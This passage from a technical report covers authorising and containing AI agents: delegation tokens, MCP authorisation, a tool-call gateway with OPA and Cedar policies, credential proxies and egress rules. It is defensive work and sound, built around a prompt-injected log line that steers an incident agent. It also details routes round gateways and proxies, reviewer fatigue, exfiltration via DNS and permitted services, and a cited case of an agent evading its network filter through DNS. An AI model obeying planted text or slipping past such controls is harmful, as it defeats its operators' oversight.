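Prakash objects that a JWT can't change once the issuer has signed it. If the checkout agent has a token for reading logs and restarting services, it can't pass only the log access to another agent without requesting a new token from the authorisation server. When the two agents belong to different organisations, they may not share a server that can issue one.

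Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets the holder of a token narrow its limits. The user's system signs the first block, which sets the allowed tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the number of times agents may pass the authority on. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with tighter limits. In Prakash's example, a coordinator receives permission to search and send email with a budget of $5, and passes on only the search permission, with a budget of $1. The receiving service checks every block and rejects the token if any block widens an earlier limit. Each step adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token with five steps takes less than a millisecond.

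Prakash also tested six kinds of attack, 100 times each. AIP rejected them all. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four kinds, including expired tokens and attempts to use a tool outside the scope, but they didn't stop agents from delegating more times than allowed or delegating without giving a reason. This is weak evidence against JWTs, because both attacks break rules that AIP defines and the test JWTs didn't include. An authorisation server could enforce a limit on delegation before issuing the next token. Repeating each attack 100 times adds little, because a signature check should give the same result each time.

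Prakash's claim that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain is too strong, because the standard provides nested `act` claims to record it. Going back to a central server also has an advantage, because the server can refuse a new token if Priya has left the company. The first version of AIP relies mainly on tokens that expire within an hour. AIP's budget limits each token separately, so another component has to track the agents' total spending.

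Prakash accepts that OAuth is better when a person logs in to a service within a single domain, but doesn't extend this to delegation between agents. But the checkout agent's tools and authorisation server belong to the same company, so the agent can ask that server for a narrower token. The argument for tokens that the holder can narrow itself is stronger when agents cross organisational boundaries. Red Hat regards Biscuit, AIP's underlying token format, as a longer-term option for the same purpose, and notes that adoption is early.

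### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to call tools, has authorisation rules based on OAuth. Under the July 2026 revision of these rules, *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an agent's client first contacts a tool server without a token. The server refuses and replies with the address of its authorisation server and, ideally, the scopes the client needs. The client then opens a browser so the user can log in and approve the request, and receives a token for that tool server.

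The tool server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. It therefore can't impersonate the user by simply forwarding the user's token to the next service. A checkout tool server needs a separate way to access the API server, such as its own ServiceAccount with constrained impersonation. MCP doesn't compute the intersection of the user's and the agent's permissions.

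The protocol's method for adding permissions can extend an agent's access beyond its original task. If the agent tries an action that its token doesn't cover, the server should reply with the missing scopes, and a client acting for a user should then request a new token with the old scopes plus the new ones. Suppose Priya's session starts with log access and the planted line makes the agent try to scale checkout. She may then get a request to approve the scaling while she is in the middle of an incident. If she approves it, the new token will allow the agent to scale checkout. The authorisation server should therefore limit the scopes each agent can receive, whatever the user approves.

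Authorisation in MCP is optional, and the OAuth rules don't cover a tool server that runs as a local process beside the agent. Such a server takes its credentials from its environment, so it will often act with the agent's own authority. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication. The scan predates the current revision of MCP, so it doesn't show how many servers have authentication now.

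The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can also create confused deputies. Its *Security Best Practices* describes tool servers that act as a proxy for an outside service and connect to it under one fixed client identity. If the outside service has stored a user's earlier approval of that identity, a malicious client that connects through the proxy can obtain access without the user's consent.

### Standards still in draft

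No finished standard covers delegation through several agents. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to record and validate a delegation chain, which differ in how much of the chain each service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent users and agents across several kinds of token, which might prevent disagreements like the one over Red Hat's claims. Individuals submitted both drafts to the IETF. The first was due to expire on 17 December 2026 and the second on 1 November 2026, unless renewed.

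South's paper for the OpenID Foundation also favours delegation in which the agent stays distinct from the user, but it is a discussion paper, not a specification. In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. For now, a team can build on token exchange, a standard since 2020, as long as it documents how its own services interpret the claims.

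### When an alert starts the agent

In the checkout incident, an alert starts the agent and there is no user. Red Hat's policy engine denies any request without a user in the chain, so it would block the agent from even reading the logs. This is safe, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that is meant to start work at three in the morning without a user.

Letting the agent act as whichever engineer is on call would be a problem because that engineer hasn't asked for anything. The audit log would also attribute the agent's actions to someone who may not know about them. If the engineer is Priya, the agent would also gain access because of an alert that an outsider may have triggered, for example by sending malformed requests like those of Pasquini and colleagues to a public website.

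The agent should act under its own identity instead. OAuth allows this, since a program acting on its own behalf involves neither delegation nor impersonation, and MCP also supports clients without a user. The agent should have permission to do only what the team would let an anonymous outsider trigger. For checkout, that means reading logs, metrics and Deployments. A team might also allow restarts if something else limits how often they happen, because waiting for an engineer loses sales too. Scaling down, changing an image or reading Secrets should wait for a person.

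When an engineer approves a larger repair, the request becomes an ordinary delegation, with the engineer as the subject and the agent as the actor. The approver's permissions then limit the change, so an engineer can't approve a restart that she isn't allowed to perform.

The agent needs a separate ServiceAccount for responding to alerts, and sessions started by a person shouldn't be able to use it. Otherwise, the agent could use that account to restart checkout at Jo's request, and the intersection would have no effect. Jo might still be able to get the restart by deliberately triggering an alert, which is another reason to limit the alert account's permissions.

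That account also needs a named owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation but not who is legally responsible for it. A delegated token at least identifies the person who asked. If an alert started the agent, the team has to record in advance who answers for its actions.

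## How can each tool call be checked before it runs?

The planted log line contains an instruction to use a tool that the agent may legitimately need. A call that scales checkout to 40 copies and one that scales it to zero differ only in a number, so permission to use the tool covers both. An admission rule can catch the bad number at the API server, but some tools, such as those that query metrics or send messages, never contact that server. An agent gateway, a proxy between agents and tool servers, can check the arguments of every call before the tool runs.

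### How specific a permission has to be

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four kinds of check on 33 variants of harmful tool calls. A list of permitted tools let 27 through. Simple checks on the arguments let 18 through, and more careful checks let six through. The strictest check, which allowed only the calls that the current task needed, let one through.

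The simple checks failed because a harmful value can be written in several forms. An attacker can register an address that ends in a trusted company's name, write a file path that leads outside the permitted directory, or send a number as text. A check has to convert arguments to a standard form before comparing them, or reject unexpected forms.

Two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, were also tested behind the task-specific check. The 1.5B model tried to make the attacker's call in 64% of attack episodes, and the attack got through in 1.3%. For the 7B model, the figures were 84% and 7.7%. The attackers did not adapt their wording to the defence, so attackers who did might succeed more often.

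### One call through the gateway

Suppose an alert has started the checkout agent, which has read the logs and now tries to restart the service. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, the agent can't contact the API server, so it sends the call to the gateway. One open-source gateway is agentgateway, a Linux Foundation project that supports MCP. The call goes through these steps:

1. The gateway authenticates the agent by its workload identity. If a person started the session, it also verifies that person's token and performs the token exchange.
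2. It builds a decision request, a record of the facts that the policy needs.
3. It sends this record to a policy engine, which returns a decision.
4. It forwards the call to the tool server, refuses it, or holds it for a person to approve.
5. It logs the call and the decision under an ID that links them to the original alert and to the API server's audit log.

The decision request for the restart might be:

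```json
{
  "agent": "incident-agent",
  "user": null,
  "tool": "k8s_rollout_restart",
  "args": {"namespace": "prod-payments", "deployment": "checkout"},
  "session": {"trigger": "alert", "restarts_last_hour": 0}
}
```

The model supplies only the tool and its arguments. The gateway has to fill in the other fields from its own records, because an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise claim to be Priya or reset the restart count.

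The policy below is for OPA and uses its language, Rego. It is a shorter, stricter variant of a policy by Podala Narasimha.

```rego
package agent.tools
import rego.v1

default decision := "deny"

in_scope if {
  input.agent == "incident-agent"
  input.args.namespace == "prod-payments"
  input.args.deployment == "checkout"
}

decision := "allow" if {
  input.tool == "k8s_logs"
  in_scope
}

decision := "hold" if {
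  input.tool == "k8s_rollout_restart"
  in_scope
  input.session.restarts_last_hour < 3
}

decision := "hold" if {
  input.tool == "k8s_scale"
  in_scope
  is_number(input.args.replicas)
  input.args.replicas >= 20
}
```

Each rule applies only if every line inside its braces is true. If no rule applies, the decision is "deny".

| Call | Result of the rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read checkout's logs | The first decision rule applies | Allow |
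| Restart checkout, with no restarts in the last hour | The second applies | Hold for approval |
| Scale checkout to zero | The third fails because 0 is less than 20 | Deny |

The policy also limits runaway restarts by refusing a fourth restart within an hour, without involving an engineer. A gateway can enforce this limit because, unlike the API server, it can count restarts for each session or service.

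The `is_number` line prevents a replica count sent as text from passing the test for at least 20 copies. Rego ranks any text above any number, so the text `"0"` would otherwise pass. Podala Narasimha's original policy has a related weakness. It refuses a scaling call if the replica count equals the number 0, but it would hold a call with the text `"0"` for approval. If an engineer approved that call, a tool server that converts text to numbers could take checkout offline.

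Podala Narasimha names Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, as an alternative to OPA. The scaling rule in Cedar might be:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"incident-agent",
  action == Action::"k8s_scale",
  resource == Deployment::"prod-payments/checkout"
)
when { context.replicas >= 20 };
```

Cedar also denies anything that no rule permits. If the count is text, the comparison produces an error, so Cedar ignores the rule and denies the call. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so to hold a call, the gateway could include an approval field in the request and hold any call that would pass only with approval.

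### Approving one exact call

When the gateway holds the restart, it shows an engineer who or what started the session, the agent's reason, the exact arguments, and a preview of the change. If she approves, the gateway stores the approval with an expiry time and a hash of the tool name and arguments. Before forwarding the call, it recomputes the hash. If a hijacked agent has replaced checkout with another service, the hashes differ and the approval doesn't apply.

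The hash would still match if the agent repeated the same restart before the approval expired, so each approval should work only once. The hash also doesn't cover the state of the cluster. Reducing checkout to 20 copies may be safe at three in the morning, when the engineer approves it, but harmful by nine. A short expiry time reduces this risk.

Approvals are only useful if people read them carefully. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who gets tired and whom an attacker can wear down with requests. The probability that the reviewer catches a harmful call is

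0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ᵏ

where *L* is the average number of approval requests per legitimate task and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. With 0.57 requests per task, the reviewer catches 75% of harmful calls at first, but only 36% after ten earlier requests. The researchers chose these numbers as assumptions and did not measure them on people.

In the simulation, when approval was used without a policy check, an attacker who fully controlled the model got a severe action approved in every episode. Even when the reviewer didn't tire or get worn down, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of episodes, because a reviewer who misses 10% of harmful calls has about a 90% chance of approving at least one of 22. The researchers propose an approval budget, which makes the gateway automatically refuse further requests after a fixed number. With a budget of three, the same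 reviewer would have about a 27% chance of approving at least one harmful call.

Requiring approval for severe actions in addition to the task-specific check made no difference, because the check had already blocked all of them. Requiring approval for minor actions in sessions where the agent had read untrusted text helped more, reducing average harm under a fully compromised model from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. But the simulation assumed that only 40% of harmless sessions involve untrusted text. The checkout agent reads logs in nearly every session, so its engineers would get more approval requests and probably tire sooner.

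### When a tool server changes after review

A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which come from the tool server. A malicious server can put instructions in a description, and can add them after a team has reviewed and approved the server. The security organisation OWASP calls this later change a rug pull.

To detect changes to a tool after its review, the gateway records a hash of the tool's description and argument format at the time of the review. Suppose the supplier of checkout's metrics tool later adds an instruction to include a password in every query. This changes the hash, so the gateway blocks the server until someone has reviewed the new description. Legitimate updates also change the hash, which adds work for reviewers. The gateway should also reject a new tool whose name is confusingly similar to an existing one, since the model might choose the wrong tool.

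Pinning a tool's description doesn't pin the code behind it. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites postmark-mcp, a package that had 15 clean releases before one added code that stole email. If the description stayed the same, checking its hash would have missed the change. A team can also require a signed image with a fixed digest for tool servers in its own cluster, but not for servers that a supplier hosts.

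A tool's results change with every call, so the gateway can't pin them. It can limit their size, remove formatting that often hides instructions, and label them as untrusted. According to Podala Narasimha, these measures lower the risk of injection but don't eliminate it.

### Four ways to decide

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, checks each tool call against the permissions of the person who sent the latest verified message, which the call must identify. If Jo writes that Priya has approved a restart, the gateway still applies Jo's permissions. The user's software signs every message with a secret key that the gateway also holds. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the text, the time and a single-use number. By default, the gateway rejects messages more than five minutes old.

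*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which ties the decision to allow a tool call to the agent making it. A passport is a signed list of the agent's capabilities and limits, such as a maximum payment. A hook in the agent's framework compares each call with the passport and a policy before the tool runs. The design doesn't verify which user sent each message.

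AC4A, developed at the University of Washington (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. A user might grant read access to a calendar for June, and any tool that reads June's events would need that permission. The application's developer writes a function that works out which resources each call affects.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning central rules that a program's user or owner can't override. SEAgent labels agents, tools and databases by properties such as sensitivity and trustworthiness, and tracks how information flows between them. One rule blocks a sensitive change if unfiltered data from an external tool could have influenced it.

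| | aiAuthZ | Open Agent Passport | AC4A | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision depends on | The latest verified user | The agent's passport | The resources a call affects | Labels and the flow of information |
| Who sets the rules | The gateway's administrator | The operator, who can use published policies | Users grant permissions, developers map calls to resources | Administrators write rules, developers assign labels |
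| Attacks that succeeded | None, with 15 models | 0 of 879 | Not measured | None on two benchmarks |
| Legitimate work lost | Completed tasks fell from 100% to 80% in one test | Not reported | Not measured | 0 to 5.13% of tasks wrongly blocked |
| Time per check | At most 0.03 ms | 53 ms median | Not measured | About 3 to 6 ms |

The absence of successful attacks in the main aiAuthZ test is weaker evidence than it appears, because every attack needed a tool reserved for the owner and the gateway treated every caller as a non-owner. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway was therefore certain to block these calls. The useful finding is that it blocked them whichever model was used, although the models' own refusal rates varied widely.

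The Open Agent Passport was tested in a public contest to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. Nobody won under the strictest policy, despite a $5,000 prize. But Uchibeke's results list that policy as granting zero capabilities and a spending limit of $0, which would also block every legitimate transfer. Elsewhere the paper describes it as allowing payments to approved recipients. The contest shows that fooling the model doesn't change the policy's decision, but not how well a policy that permits useful work would resist attacks. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the contest and develops the software.

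Identity checks also help less against planted text than against impersonation. Kodathala tested aiAuthZ and a version that checked only arguments against nine documented types of agent failure. The full system blocked all nine, while the reduced version blocked four, because the other five involved someone posing as an authorised user. In a separate banking test, aiAuthZ's list of approved payees blocked seven calls induced by planted text. The identity check did not block them because they came from within the real user's session, like any call the log line induces in Priya's. The list also blocked a genuine payment to a new payee, which is why fewer tasks succeeded.

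SEAgent's rule directly addresses planted text, but it would be hard to apply in the checkout example. Labeling the log tool as an unfiltered external source would block every restart that follows a look at the logs, while labeling it as trusted would let the planted line through. SEAgent's low rate of wrongly blocked tasks comes from a benchmark in which only a Wikipedia tool triggered the rule, so it is weak evidence for an agent that has to act on untrusted data. SEAgent can ask the user instead of blocking the call, but that brings back approval fatigue. It also allows any call that no rule matches, including harmful calls the team forgot to write a rule for.

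AC4A would be useful where several tools can do the same damage. For example, an agent could reduce the number of copies of checkout through a scaling tool, a general editing tool or the autoscaler's settings. If the developer mapped all three to the same resource, one permission would cover them. But AC4A doesn't yet support conditions such as "at least 20 copies". Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining the mappings its biggest practical limitation.

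Speed is not a good reason to choose between these designs, because all of the checks are much faster than a model call. In Kodathala's tests, a single call took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. The 53 ms for the Open Agent Passport also isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because it includes looking up the passport and signing the decision.

### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, influenced much of this work. One model writes a plan from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from that text. An interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks that value before passing it to a tool. Text planted by an attacker can therefore affect the values but not the sequence of tools.

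*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results from CaMeL's developers, in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens.

Ji and colleagues later showed how much damage an attacker can do by changing a value in a tool call. In their test, a homeowner asked an agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to the message. CaMeL followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access. A rule against taking IDs from messages would have prevented this, but also blocked the homeowner's request.

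CaMeL's approach suits tasks that can be planned in advance, but an agent investigating a problem with checkout has to choose its next step from what it finds in the logs. Podala Narasimha suggests a looser version, in which one agent reads the logs and sends a structured summary to another that plans the repair. The summary could still contain a false diagnosis, so the gateway would need to check the planner's calls.

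Progent, by Shi and colleagues, is closer to the OPA policy above because it checks each tool call against fixed rules about tools and their arguments. Its developers reported that it reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They also wrote an attack specifically to get around Progent, and 2.6% of attempts succeeded, but they tried only one hand-written template on a weak model.

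*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences by using a language model to rewrite attacks to get past each one. Five of the defences had stopped nearly all of the original attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but of these only Progent withstood the rewritten ones. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so results may differ on newer ones, though fixed rules should depend less on the model than a filter or a warning in the prompt does.

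Rules about arguments are harder to apply when an agent can run any shell command. To test Progent on such an agent, *INFUSE* (2026) had to break each command into parts and compare them with a list of permitted operations. A tool that accepts only a Deployment's name and a number leaves much less to interpret, so the checkout agent should have tools like that instead of a shell.

### Routes around the gateway

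All of these checks depend on complete mediation, the security principle that every action must pass through the check. Kodathala found that actions can easily bypass it. When two agent programs kept their built-in shell, file and web tools alongside the gateway, the model used a built-in tool to carry out the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request.

The location of the check matters too. The Open Agent Passport's hook runs in the agent's framework, and Uchibeke assumes that an attacker does not control the framework. Podala Narasimha treats the agent's process as untrusted, so a hook inside it is not enough. A separate gateway can still check calls from a hijacked agent, provided the agent has no other way to reach the tools.

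For checkout, the team has to close several routes:

- The agent's program might include a shell and a Kubernetes token, which would let it call the API server directly.
- The tool server might accept connections from any pod, so the agent could skip the gateway.
- Another agent or automation service might accept requests from the checkout agent and carry them out with its own permissions.
- The tool server might interpret arguments differently from the gateway, as with the text `"0"`.

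Engineers can test the first two by trying to connect to the API server and each tool server from inside the agent's pod, and every attempt should fail. They can also compare the API server's audit log with the gateway's log. If a tool server changed checkout and the gateway's log has no matching entry, the request bypassed the gateway. Kodathala's strongest protection is to keep credentials at the gateway, so a tool outside it has none to authenticate with.

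Closing every other route makes the agent depend on the gateway. If the gateway or its policy engine fails during an incident, the safe default is to refuse all calls, so engineers have to make the repair without the agent.

### Permitted actions that are still harmful

A policy can determine whether the agent may restart checkout, but not whether a restart will help. An attacker can also cause harm without breaking the policy. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a fully compromised model still caused an unauthorised effect in 23.1% of episodes under the task-specific check. These were low-severity actions, such as writing false statements in a permitted report or putting a phishing link in a permitted email. The researchers conclude that more argument checks would not prevent them, because the arguments are valid and the harm is in the content.

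Calls that are each acceptable can also cause harm together, like the stepwise cuts to the number of checkout copies or, in Uchibeke's example, several small payments that together exceed a limit. The gateway can keep a running total, but only if someone has anticipated the sequence and written a rule for it.

If a call is held for approval, a person has to decide whether it should run, and may have to rely on an explanation that the attacker has influenced, like the false diagnoses in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. The approval request should therefore also include the original log lines and their source, so the engineer can check whether the explanation came from the application or from text a stranger entered into it.

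## What can a compromised agent still reach?

The gateway checks tool calls, but an attacker who controls the checkout agent may be able to do more than call tools. If the agent can run scripts, the attacker can use them to read files in the agent's container, open network connections and probe the node's operating system.

### Keys in ordinary files

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine AI agents that a healthcare technology company ran in production on virtual machines. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Claude as the model. The agents needed keys for services such as GitHub, Slack and the model provider. OpenClaw stores these keys in configuration files, but some were also in `.bashrc`. The shell runs the commands in this file when it starts, and can then pass the keys to every program started from that shell.

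An audit on 11 March 2026 found the following problems:

| Severity | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| High | 12 keys in one agent's `.bashrc` | Fixed the same day |
| High | A configuration file with credentials that every user of the machine could read | Fixed the same day |
| High | The same problem on a second machine | Fixed the same day |
| High | A key for the model service in another agent's `.bashrc` | Fixed the same day |
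| Medium (four findings) | Settings files scattered through the working directories of two machines, some with tokens | Open |

The other six machines had nothing above low severity. The repairs removed the keys from the shell files, saved backups and restricted the configuration files to their owners. After a discovery like this, a team should also replace the keys, because another program may have copied them and a backup of the shell file may still contain them.

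The auditor, Tony, is also an OpenClaw agent, and it can log in to all nine machines and manage audit-log settings in the cloud account. It searches shell files, command histories and the other agents' working directories for exposed keys. An attacker who has hijacked one agent could therefore plant an instruction in a file that Tony will read, and gain access to the whole fleet if Tony follows it.

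Maiti acknowledges that Tony is the most valuable target in the fleet. The company restricts Tony's cloud permissions and records its actions in a log that it can't edit. The log would help an investigation but wouldn't stop an attacker from using Tony to collect keys. Maiti suggests replacing Tony with a conventional scanner or giving the scanning and repair functions separate permissions. A conventional scanner seems better, since finding keys and comparing file permissions don't require a language model.

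All of these findings come from VMs. The paper also presents a Kubernetes design with a credential proxy, egress rules and gVisor. Its abstract describes the design as deployed, but Section 6.4 calls the Kubernetes version the "current migration target". The audit is good evidence that keys accumulate on agents' machines, but it doesn't test the Kubernetes controls. Maiti claims that the design directly mitigates nine of eleven known attack patterns, based on matching controls to attacks without testing them. The paper refers to a 90-day deployment, although its dated steps cover only 36 days.

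### How a credential proxy works

A credential proxy adds a secret to an agent's outgoing request, so the agent never holds the secret. Suppose the company keeps checkout's metrics with an outside monitoring service that accepts only a long-lived API key. In Maiti's design, the proxy is a sidecar, a second container in the agent's pod, and a query goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the query to the proxy at a local address, without a key.
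2. The proxy checks the destination, the size of the request and the number of recent requests against its rules.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the key, which only its own container can read.
4. The proxy sends the request to the monitoring service over an encrypted connection.
5. It returns the response to the agent.

The proxy in *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) is stricter. It also checks the request's path and body structure, rejects any authorisation header the agent supplies, and removes credentials from responses.

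Some programs won't run without a key in their settings. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) gives them a meaningless placeholder string instead. Each agent runs in its own small VM on a single host, outside Kubernetes. A proxy outside the VM replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only in one header and only for hosts that the operator has linked to that key. The proxy has to decrypt the request to do this, so the agent's software must trust a certificate that the proxy controls.

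Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal with prompts that told an agent to reveal its API key. The agent leaked the key in every trial when it held the key directly and in none when it used CapSeal. This follows almost directly from the design, because an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have. CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a request. The researchers also ran a more interesting test of whether CapSeal prevents unauthorised use of a key. No attempt succeeded under any of the systems, including those that gave the agent the key, so this test doesn't show that CapSeal helps prevent misuse.

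In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar product from inside the environment where an agent's code runs. They looked for credentials in environment variables, request headers and common file locations, and sent requests to services that repeat back whatever they receive. They found no credentials, though an authenticated request to GitHub still succeeded. All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the researchers work for the company that makes the product, and they didn't test routes such as redirects from a permitted site to another site.

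A configuration error also broke one integration. The provider expected its key in the URL, but the proxy put it in a header, so the provider rejected the request. The key stayed safe. A team should test each service before relying on the proxy during an incident.

### Using a key without holding it

An attacker who controls the agent can't copy the key but can still use it through the proxy, which makes the proxy a confused deputy. If the monitoring key also allows its holder to silence alerts, the attacker can silence the alerts for checkout, and the monitoring service receives a valid request with a valid key.

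Kenney and colleagues estimated how much their product reduces various risks, scoring each risk out of 25. They lowered the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a key with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are their judgements, not measurements, but the smaller reduction for excessive permissions makes sense because hiding a key doesn't limit what it can do.

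The team should therefore use a read-only key for metrics if the service offers one. Otherwise, the proxy can reject any request whose path or format isn't needed for metric queries. This filtering is similar to the gateway's checks on tool arguments, and one component can do both.

Keeping the key in the proxy instead of the agent gives the team more control, even if the key is powerful. If the agent held the key, an attacker could copy it and use it from any computer until someone replaced it. An attacker who can use the key only through the proxy loses access when the team stops the agent or disconnects it from the proxy, and the proxy's log shows which requests used the key.

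### Whether the proxy needs its own pod

Containers in the same pod have separate filesystems but share a network address. Agyn, the platform by Benkovich and Valkov, protects secrets by putting each one only in the container that needs it, usually the one running a tool server, and never in the agent's container. The separate filesystems also prevent a compromised tool server from reading the agent's files. Benkovich and Valkov don't report testing this separation.

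The shared network address is a problem for a credential proxy because a Kubernetes NetworkPolicy applies to the whole pod. If the policy lets the proxy contact the monitoring service, the agent's container can contact it directly too. The agent has no key for the service, but the attacker could supply a key for their own account and upload checkout's customer data there. The proxy's rules wouldn't apply because the request would bypass the proxy.

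In Maiti's design, a compromised agent can bypass the proxy and contact services such as GitHub directly. The proxy runs in the agent's pod, and the pod's list of permitted destinations includes the services that the proxy contacts. Putting the proxy in a separate pod solves the problem, because the agent's policy can then permit the proxy but not GitHub.

A separate proxy takes more work to run than a sidecar. A sidecar can accept any request from its own pod, but a separate proxy has to authenticate the agent, for example with mutual TLS. If several agents share a proxy, it also has to keep their keys separate, and an attacker who compromises it gains all the keys.

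A team that keeps the proxy in the agent's pod should at least control which container receives the ServiceAccount token. Kubernetes normally mounts the token in every container. The pod specification below turns this off and mounts a token only in the proxy's container.

```yaml
spec:
  serviceAccountName: incident-agent
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  volumes:
  - name: metrics-token
    projected:
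      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          audience: metrics-service
          expirationSeconds: 600
          path: token
  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.example/incident-agent
  - name: credential-proxy
    image: registry.example/credential-proxy
    volumeMounts:
    - name: metrics-token
      mountPath: /var/run/metrics-token
      readOnly: true
```

The volume belongs to the pod, but only containers that list it under `volumeMounts` can read it. The agent's container does not list it. The same method works for a volume that contains a Secret.

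Two things can undo this separation between containers in a pod. The setting `shareProcessNamespace` lets containers see one another's processes and sometimes access one another's files through them, so it should stay off. On GKE, the node's metadata server identifies pods rather than containers, so any container in the pod can request the pod's cloud credentials without a token file.

### Egress rules by address

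By default, Kubernetes lets a pod contact any other pod and, in most clusters, any address on the internet. The egress policy below restricts this for the checkout agent. It assumes that the gateway also forwards the agent's requests to its model.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  namespace: agents
  name: incident-agent-egress
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: incident-agent}
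  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agent-gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
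```

The first rule permits DNS lookups, and the second permits connections to the gateway. The policy blocks everything else, including the API server. An attacker who finds a ServiceAccount token in the pod therefore can't use it from the pod, though it might work from elsewhere if the attacker copies it out.

NetworkPolicies are additive, so if another policy in the namespace lets all pods contact the internet, the checkout agent can too, whatever its own policy contains. If the cluster's network software doesn't support NetworkPolicies, Kubernetes stores them but nothing enforces them. The connection tests that look for routes around the gateway would also reveal this lack of enforcement.

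### Egress rules by hostname

A standard NetworkPolicy can permit a range of IP addresses but not a name such as `api.github.com`. Large services change their addresses often, so a list of addresses soon goes out of date. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends hostname rules, which network software such as Cilium supports. In a Cilium policy, the rule for a model provider might be:

```yaml
- toFQDNs:
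  - matchName: model.example.com
  toPorts:
  - ports:
    - {port: "443", protocol: TCP}
```

When the agent looks up `model.example.com`, Cilium records the addresses in the response and permits connections to them. Because Cilium filters by address, the rule may also let the agent contact other websites that share those addresses.

An egress proxy can be more precise because it receives the requested name. Ghosh's proxy looks up the name itself, rejects private addresses, and connects to the address it has just checked, so an attacker can't redirect the connection by changing the name's address after the check. For encrypted websites, the proxy also requires the name in the connection's opening message to match the requested name. It blocks cloud metadata addresses even if the operator's list permits them, because a program can often obtain the machine's own cloud credentials there.

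| Method | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Address rule | The destination's IP address | Addresses change, and unrelated services can share one |
| Hostname rule in the network | The addresses that a permitted name leads to | Unrelated services can still share an address |
| Egress proxy | The name in each request | The proxy can't see the content of connections it doesn't decrypt |

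DNS needs its own restriction because a lookup can carry data out of the cluster. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which its network filter didn't cover. Podala Narasimha's example policy permits lookups of any name, which leaves this route open. The policy for the checkout agent above has the same problem if the cluster's DNS server forwards outside names. Cilium can restrict lookups to particular names. In Tracekit Box, the agent makes no DNS queries because the proxy does the lookups.

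The checkout agent needs to reach very few hostnames. If it contacts only the gateway, a standard NetworkPolicy is enough for its pod, and only the gateway and the tool servers need hostname rules. A coding agent that installs packages from the internet would need a longer list of allowed hostnames, and data could leave through each one.

### Permitted destinations that carry data out

A hostname rule controls which service the agent contacts, but not whose account it uses there. Maiti argues that egress rules stop a hijacked agent from sending data to arbitrary webhook addresses (web addresses that accept automated messages). But the rules let the company's operations agents reach Slack's webhook host and Telegram's API. Anyone can create a Slack workspace or a Telegram bot, so an attacker could have the agent send data to one they control.

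Other services pass data on as part of their normal work. Ghosh gives the example of a proxy for Go packages, which fetches them from other servers at the agent's request. Those servers can then receive data from an agent that can't contact them directly.

The model provider is the hardest destination to restrict because the agent can't work without it. Everything in the agent's context goes to the provider. If the agent reads logs that contain customers' addresses, those addresses leave the cluster even without an attack. Podala Narasimha considers this a remaining risk that companies have to manage through contracts and rules about where the provider stores data.

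The team can close some of these routes with a proxy that decrypts requests and always uses the company's own credentials. The proxy can reject any request that uses an attacker's key for the model provider, as CapSeal does with authorisation headers. Private connections to the provider and, on Google Cloud, a perimeter around Google's services can also help.

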